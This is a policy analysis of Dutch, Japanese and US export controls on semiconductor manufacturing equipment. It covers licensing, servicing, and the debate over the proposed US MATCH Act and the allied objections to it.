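The next expansion took effect on 1 April 2025 and covered more of the manufacturing process. Chipmakers have to inspect wafers between steps, because an error costs far less when found early than when found in a finished chip. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added systems that inspect patterned wafers of 300 millimetres or more and can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. It covers only those that use one of four technologies, such as light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres or two or more electron beams.

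The amendment also added tools that measure overlay (the alignment between layers) to within 0.5 nanometres and either fit into the line that coats and develops wafers or can switch wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds. Keeping layers aligned to 1.5 nanometres requires a considerably finer measuring tool. Other new entries covered deposition and cleaning equipment, and software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks. Another covers equipment that increases by at least 1% the number of wafers a listed lithography machine processes per hour. Otherwise, a company could have increased the output of a machine already in China without exporting a new one.

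When the EU expanded Annex I in November 2025, the Dutch government removed the overlapping entries from its own list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that these entries covered lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, EUV pellicles and three kinds of deposition equipment. Customs converted the existing licences automatically. The government also repealed a separate national list, which had covered AI chips and quantum computers, because Annex I now covered everything on it.

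The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i stayed on the Dutch list, along with the measuring tools, throughput upgrades and most of the equipment added in April 2025. Exporters in every EU state now need a licence for the newest immersion machines, but the Dutch list covers the older ones only when they leave from the Netherlands. If a German chipmaker sold a used NXT:1980i to a buyer in China, German officials would need a national measure or the Dutch entry, applied through Article 10, to control the sale. In 2023 Schreinemacher doubted that many states would copy the Dutch list, since few have companies that make such equipment, but this leaves out second-hand machines sold by chipmakers.

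### Japan's 23 items

Japan controlled a longer list of equipment from the start. The trade ministry, METI, published a draft on 31 March 2023, and the final version took effect on 23 July. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) states that the controls are meant to prevent military use, complement the Wassenaar Arrangement and take account of other countries' recent controls on chip equipment.

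The 23 items on Japan's list cover eleven kinds of equipment for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. They include immersion lithography machines, which Nikon makes, and machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for EUV printing and develop them afterwards. The inspection item covers equipment for finding defects in EUV masks. China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so the EUV items would chiefly hinder a Chinese attempt to build its own EUV production line.

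The ordinance names no country. Nishimura said it covered all destinations and that METI might approve exports where it saw no risk of military use. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a Washington think tank's translation of the rules, makes the same point in response to press reports that presented them as aimed at China. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) agrees that the text is neutral but notes that it followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands on restricting exports to China. The Dutch government also called its measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

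Japan's licensing process depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, a company can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments within a set scope. It must first show that it has a sound internal system for complying with export rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. For about 160 others, including China, METI examines each transaction. According to CISTEC, the ministry drew up the group of 42 by taking the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore. Japan thus used membership of Wassenaar, the paralysed chip-control forum, as a rough measure of trust.

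Japan and the Netherlands evidently continued to coordinate after their first lists. METI expanded Japan's list on 28 May 2025, eight weeks after the Dutch expansion took effect. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) uses the same figures as the Dutch decree for defect inspection (21 nanometres), overlay measurement (0.5 nanometres) and wavelength switching (25 milliseconds). Both governments dropped the vacuum condition from their entries on crystal growth, so a supplier can no longer escape the control by redesigning that part of the machine.

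The Dutch entry on lithography upgrades applies to any equipment that raises a machine's throughput by 1%. The Japanese entry, read literally, applies only if the equipment also brings resolution to 45 nanometres or less and overlay to 2.4 nanometres or less. A device that made a machine faster without improving its accuracy could therefore need a licence in the Netherlands but not under this entry in Japan.

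Other Japanese additions include imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer's coating, and new kinds of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. METI widened an existing etching entry by cutting the required number of separately heated zones on the wafer holder from 20 to 10. It loosened at least one other entry, on equipment for depositing hard carbon layers, by raising the minimum thickness from 100 nanometres to 2 micrometres. The revision also listed AI chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more, if they can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. A further revision of Japan's emerging-technology entries took effect on 14 February 2026, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025).

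### Differences from the US controls

On items alone, Japan's first list was in some respects stricter than the American one. CISTEC estimate that a single Japanese deposition entry covered at least 95% of what the United States had listed under its entry for deposition equipment in October 2022, and that the ten other Japanese deposition entries had no equivalent there. The United States has since added many of its own. The lasting differences concern who can buy and how officials decide:

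| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Listed equipment, plus unlisted items going to advanced chip factories in China | Listed equipment only | Listed equipment only |
| Destinations | Chiefly China and other countries under a US arms embargo; some items worldwide | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with bulk licences for 42 countries and regions |
| Named buyers | Entity List of companies that need a licence even for many ordinary goods | None in the decree | None in the ordinance |
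| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for most Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | Case by case |

The table compares the lists and leaves out catch-all rules, which can add requirements in all three countries. Washington was dissatisfied because an unlisted Dutch or Japanese machine could go to a Chinese company on the US Entity List without a licence under either allied list, even if an American competitor could not sell that company a similar machine.

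Case-by-case licensing makes outcomes hard to predict from the law. Bits&Chips reported in 2023 that people in the industry expected the Dutch government to refuse applications for Chinese customers. Consistently refusing them would come close to the American presumption of denial, but would be easier to reverse, because a minister could change the practice without amending a rule or telling the public.

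### Licences and trade since 2023

The Dutch ministry expected companies to submit 24 licence applications at the outset under the 2023 decree and 20 a year after that. It expected the 2024 expansion to add nine at the outset and five a year after that. These forecasts cannot show how many machines the government blocked, because one application may cover several machines and a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

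Chinese buyers took delivery of a great deal of equipment while the rules were coming in. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, which included the last two months before the Dutch licence requirement. It was 49% in the first quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 27% by the last quarter. Japan's trade followed a similar course, with about half of its chipmaking equipment exports going to China in early 2024.

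Some of the surge was surely stockpiling. Chinese buyers had nearly six months between Schreinemacher's letter and the date the decree took effect, and almost four months in the Japanese case. But ASML attributed much of its increase to orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2022 or earlier, which it had been too busy to fill. Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share. The figures include dry machines and older immersion models that neither list covered in 2023, so purchases by factories making chips for cars could account for part of the rise.

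The later expansions had less visible effects. ASML said it expected no impact on its business from the April 2025 rules, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*. That may mean the new entries covered few of its sales to China, or that it had already left those sales out of its forecasts. Customs statistics don't distinguish between these explanations, because they group machines by broad function and don't record overlay, so a scanner with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres can appear under the same code as one with an overlay of 3 nanometres.

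## Servicing, diversion and US pressure on allies to match its rules

Export licences for new machines do not affect the ones that Chinese factories already own. Those machines still need maintenance, spare parts, software updates and technical support, much of which comes from the companies that built them. The United States has urged the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict this servicing. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, under which Washington would impose the restrictions itself if its allies did not.

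### Why installed machines need their makers

A lithography machine gradually goes out of adjustment as its lenses warm up and distort slightly and parts of its laser wear out. Engineers also have to recalibrate the tables that hold the wafers. Factory staff do the routine work, but the maker supplies replacement modules, diagnostic software and specialists for harder faults. Servicing and upgrades accounted for about €6.5 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion in worldwide sales in 2024.

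A factory that lost this support could keep running for a while by using up its stock of parts, taking one machine apart to repair another, and putting up with more downtime and more faulty chips. How long it could do so is uncertain and probably depends on the type of machine. A cleaning tool has fewer parts that only one company can make than an immersion scanner does.

### What Dutch and EU law covers

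Dutch law covers the goods used in servicing better than the work itself. Because the 2023 decree also covers specially designed parts and related software, ASML has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024 to send spare parts and software updates for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The trade minister could stop much of the servicing without a new law by refusing these licences. But a standard pump or cable may not count as "specially designed", and a part in a Chinese warehouse has already left the EU, so moving it to a nearby factory is not an export.

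Servicing itself comes under Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers technical assistance. This includes repair, maintenance, training and advice, whether an engineer travels to China or helps by telephone from Veldhoven. But the provider needs a licence only if the authority has told it that the machine may be intended for one of the uses in Article 4, such as weapons of mass destruction or a military end use in an embargoed country. A provider that knows of such a use must report it. Officials have the same difficulties applying this rule to commercial chip factories in China as they do with the catch-all for unlisted goods.

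Article 8 also covers only assistance with items in Annex I. The two older immersion models are only on the Dutch national list, so the article applies to them only if a member state extends it. It exempts the minimum help needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item that has an export licence. It applies to providers based in the EU and to help given from there, which probably leaves out a Chinese engineer who works for ASML's local subsidiary without support from Europe.

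### How US law covers machines made abroad

The US government can claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is usually 25% for China. A €60 million Dutch machine with €9 million of controlled US parts would be at 15%, so US export law would not cover it unless officials lowered the threshold, as they did for some ASML machines in 2023.

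The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item, even one with no American parts, if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, and modern machines contain chips, so US officials could claim jurisdiction over a Japanese etching tool because it has a controller chip made in Taiwan.

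On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools going to China, and to a wider range going to 16 companies on the Entity List. It also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for the same sales. But it exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The exemption preserved the advantage that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had over American ones in selling to some Chinese companies.

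### The two texts of the MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is meant to end that advantage. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced it on 13 April with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The bill would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment that China cannot replace and the factories to cut off. The departments would also start asking allies at once for countrywide controls on that equipment, and for licence requirements on supplying or servicing the listed factories. In both cases the allies would have to deny the licences.

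After 150 days, the departments would certify for each ally either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that ally's exports and servicing. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. Commerce could lift the US measures once the ally matched them, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

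The Senate text covers all DUV immersion machines, so the overlay limits that shaped the Dutch list would no longer matter. The listed factories would include every site belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC (China's largest contract chipmaker), the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, and any Chinese maker of chip equipment. Even a SMIC factory that makes only simple chips for household appliances would lose foreign servicing. Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt from the countrywide controls.

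In June Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, filed a milder version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The two compare as follows:

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
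| Exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Exporters have some room to argue for an exception under a presumption of denial, but almost none under a policy of denial. The House wording on servicing is less clear than it appears in the table. The operative clauses require only a licence, but a reporting clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase comes directly after the presumption of denial for exports, so a future administration could interpret it as extending the presumption to servicing.

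Both texts define the items concerned to include foreign products with any US content, and any product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology. Both also let Commerce act indirectly, by restricting what foreign companies do with essential American components. The House amendment gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example. ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so Commerce could allow their export to Veldhoven only if they did not go into machines for China.

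### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). That bill probably didn't include Baumgartner's amendment, though the evidence is indirect. When American Compass and two other groups wrote to House leaders asking for the MATCH Act to go into the final defence bill, the only House vote they cited was the committee's. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reported on 26 November that lawmakers still wanted to attach the act.

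The manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill, a package of changes assembled by the bill's managers, reportedly includes a stronger version of the MATCH Act than the House committee's. The wording of that version may differ from the April bill's. Congress is expected to take up the defence legislation in December, and as of 5 December no version of the MATCH Act is law. Attaching the Act to the defence bill improves its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members rarely vote it down over a single provision.

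### The sponsors' argument

The sponsors first point to the sales that allied rules still permit. In October 2025 the House select committee on China published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and accounted for about 39% of their sales. The committee found that foreign toolmakers could supply some Chinese companies that American ones could not. This is good evidence of a gap, but the $38 billion total overstates its size, because three of the five companies are American and sold under US rules, and the figure includes equipment for ordinary chips that no government had tried to stop.

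A servicing ban would also work only if Chinese factories depend on foreign engineers. This was partly tested in October 2022, when the United States barred its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip factories in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC. About a year later TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a YMTC memory chip that was among the most advanced on sale. Opponents of a ban can cite this as proof that Chinese factories cope without American support. Supporters can answer that YMTC still had Japanese and European suppliers, whose servicing they also want to stop. Lithography machines are likely to be harder than other tools to maintain without foreign help, since ASML and Nikon are the only established makers of immersion machines.

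The sponsors set deadlines because they think diplomacy alone takes too long, and the record partly supports them. Japan's first list took effect about nine months after the US controls of October 2022, and the Dutch list about eleven months after. The Netherlands did not add the NXT:1980i until almost two years after those controls, and Chinese customers bought heavily in the meantime. But the allies did act, and the Senate's 150-day deadline is shorter than any timetable they have managed. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took nearly six months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands about seven, so both would have missed that deadline but met one of 240 days. If a deadline is set in advance, Chinese buyers also know how long they have to stockpile, a risk noted in both texts.

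The most doubtful step in the case for the MATCH Act is the claim that Washington can extend its law to allied goods without losing more cooperation than it gains. The sponsors have one encouraging precedent, since the Dutch government added ASML's older immersion machines to its export control list eleven months after the United States claimed jurisdiction over them. But the Dutch then regained the power to decide each license application, while under the MATCH Act they would regain only the power to refuse. Washington also relies on allied officials for help it cannot easily compel, such as customs checks, intelligence about buyers and agreement on future control lists.

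### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that another country should not decide what a Dutch company may sell. Quell reported that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the plan "extremely unwise" and sought support from France. On 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU sides with the Dutch, holding that controls should be "agreed not imposed", as The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight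 over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) put it.

The sponsors can reply that the U.S. Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement as the best path and directs officials to consider positive incentives. This answers the complaint about tone better than the complaint about sovereignty, because an ally that declined the agreement would face the same controls anyway. The House amendment gives Europeans another reason for suspicion, because it forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm the technological leadership of US companies relative to allied companies. American toolmakers lose orders when only they face restrictions, so it is fair to seek equal rules for them and their allied competitors, but that is a commercial aim as well as a security one.

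Another objection is that a cutoff would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. The Dutch parliament made a similar point in a letter to Congress, warning that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers that fear losing support for a foreign tool have a strong reason to try a domestic one, even if it is worse, and their orders pay for its improvement. The bill partly addresses this by targeting equipment that China cannot yet make in comparable quality. In the Senate version, China must also be unable to meet 75% of the demand from countries of concern. The bill also cuts off Chinese toolmakers from foreign components. The objection therefore seems stronger for etching and cleaning tools, where Chinese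 suppliers are further along, than for immersion lithography.

The cost to ASML would be large but bearable. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, well below the share in early 2024. Demand for AI chips has lifted its quarterly sales to a record €11.7 billion, and the company has said before that orders elsewhere would make up for lost Chinese ones. Lost revenue alone is therefore a weaker objection than it was two years ago, though smaller suppliers may be less able to absorb the loss.

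A servicing ban could also hurt consumers outside China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) compares such a ban with the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, when China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers ran short within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because an export ban takes effect immediately, while unserviced machines decline over time. But the Senate text covers whole companies, including their factories for ordinary chips, so some disruption to the supply of cars and appliances seems likely.

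### The suspected EUV machine

A dispute over diversion added to the pressure in June 2026. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component or module specially designed for one. ASML also denies an accusation by anonymous officials that it acted in bad faith over exports of EUV-related equipment. The officials declined to provide evidence.

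ASML has the stronger argument about complete machines. An EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes, and the company builds few of them and has to service them constantly, so it would very probably notice if one went missing. Finished AI chips are far easier to divert. Parts are also easier to divert than complete machines, because they fit in a crate and pass through second-hand dealers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML equipment. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. If US intelligence picked up signs of EUV activity in China, a project like this could explain them without any illegal shipment by ASML.

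On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the bloc's export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). His claim is as hard for outsiders to check as Lutnick's suspicion. Even if it is true, it doesn't address the sponsors' main objection, which is to sales and servicing that allied law allows.

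### Pax Silica and Japan

On 23 June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. The European Commission joined the same day. Sjoerdsma, who signed the declaration for the Netherlands, had gone to Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped to show Congress that it was a reliable partner whose existing restrictions were enough. Neither text of the bill mentions Pax Silica, so membership does not exempt the Netherlands.

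Japan was already a member, and the bill would affect it in much the same way. The bill counts any friendly country that makes the listed equipment as an "allied supplier country", which includes Japan because Nikon makes immersion machines and Tokyo Electron makes deposition and etching tools. Japan would have to replace its case-by-case licensing for China with near-automatic refusal and restrict servicing.

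Japan's position on the MATCH Act is harder to establish than the Netherlands'. Its earlier caution is easier to explain, because Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Bloomberg also reported that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. The Japanese government expanded its equipment list in 2025 but kept its case-by-case approach. If the United States imposed the servicing ban, Japan could tell China that it had no choice, but Japanese companies would still be the easiest targets for retaliation.
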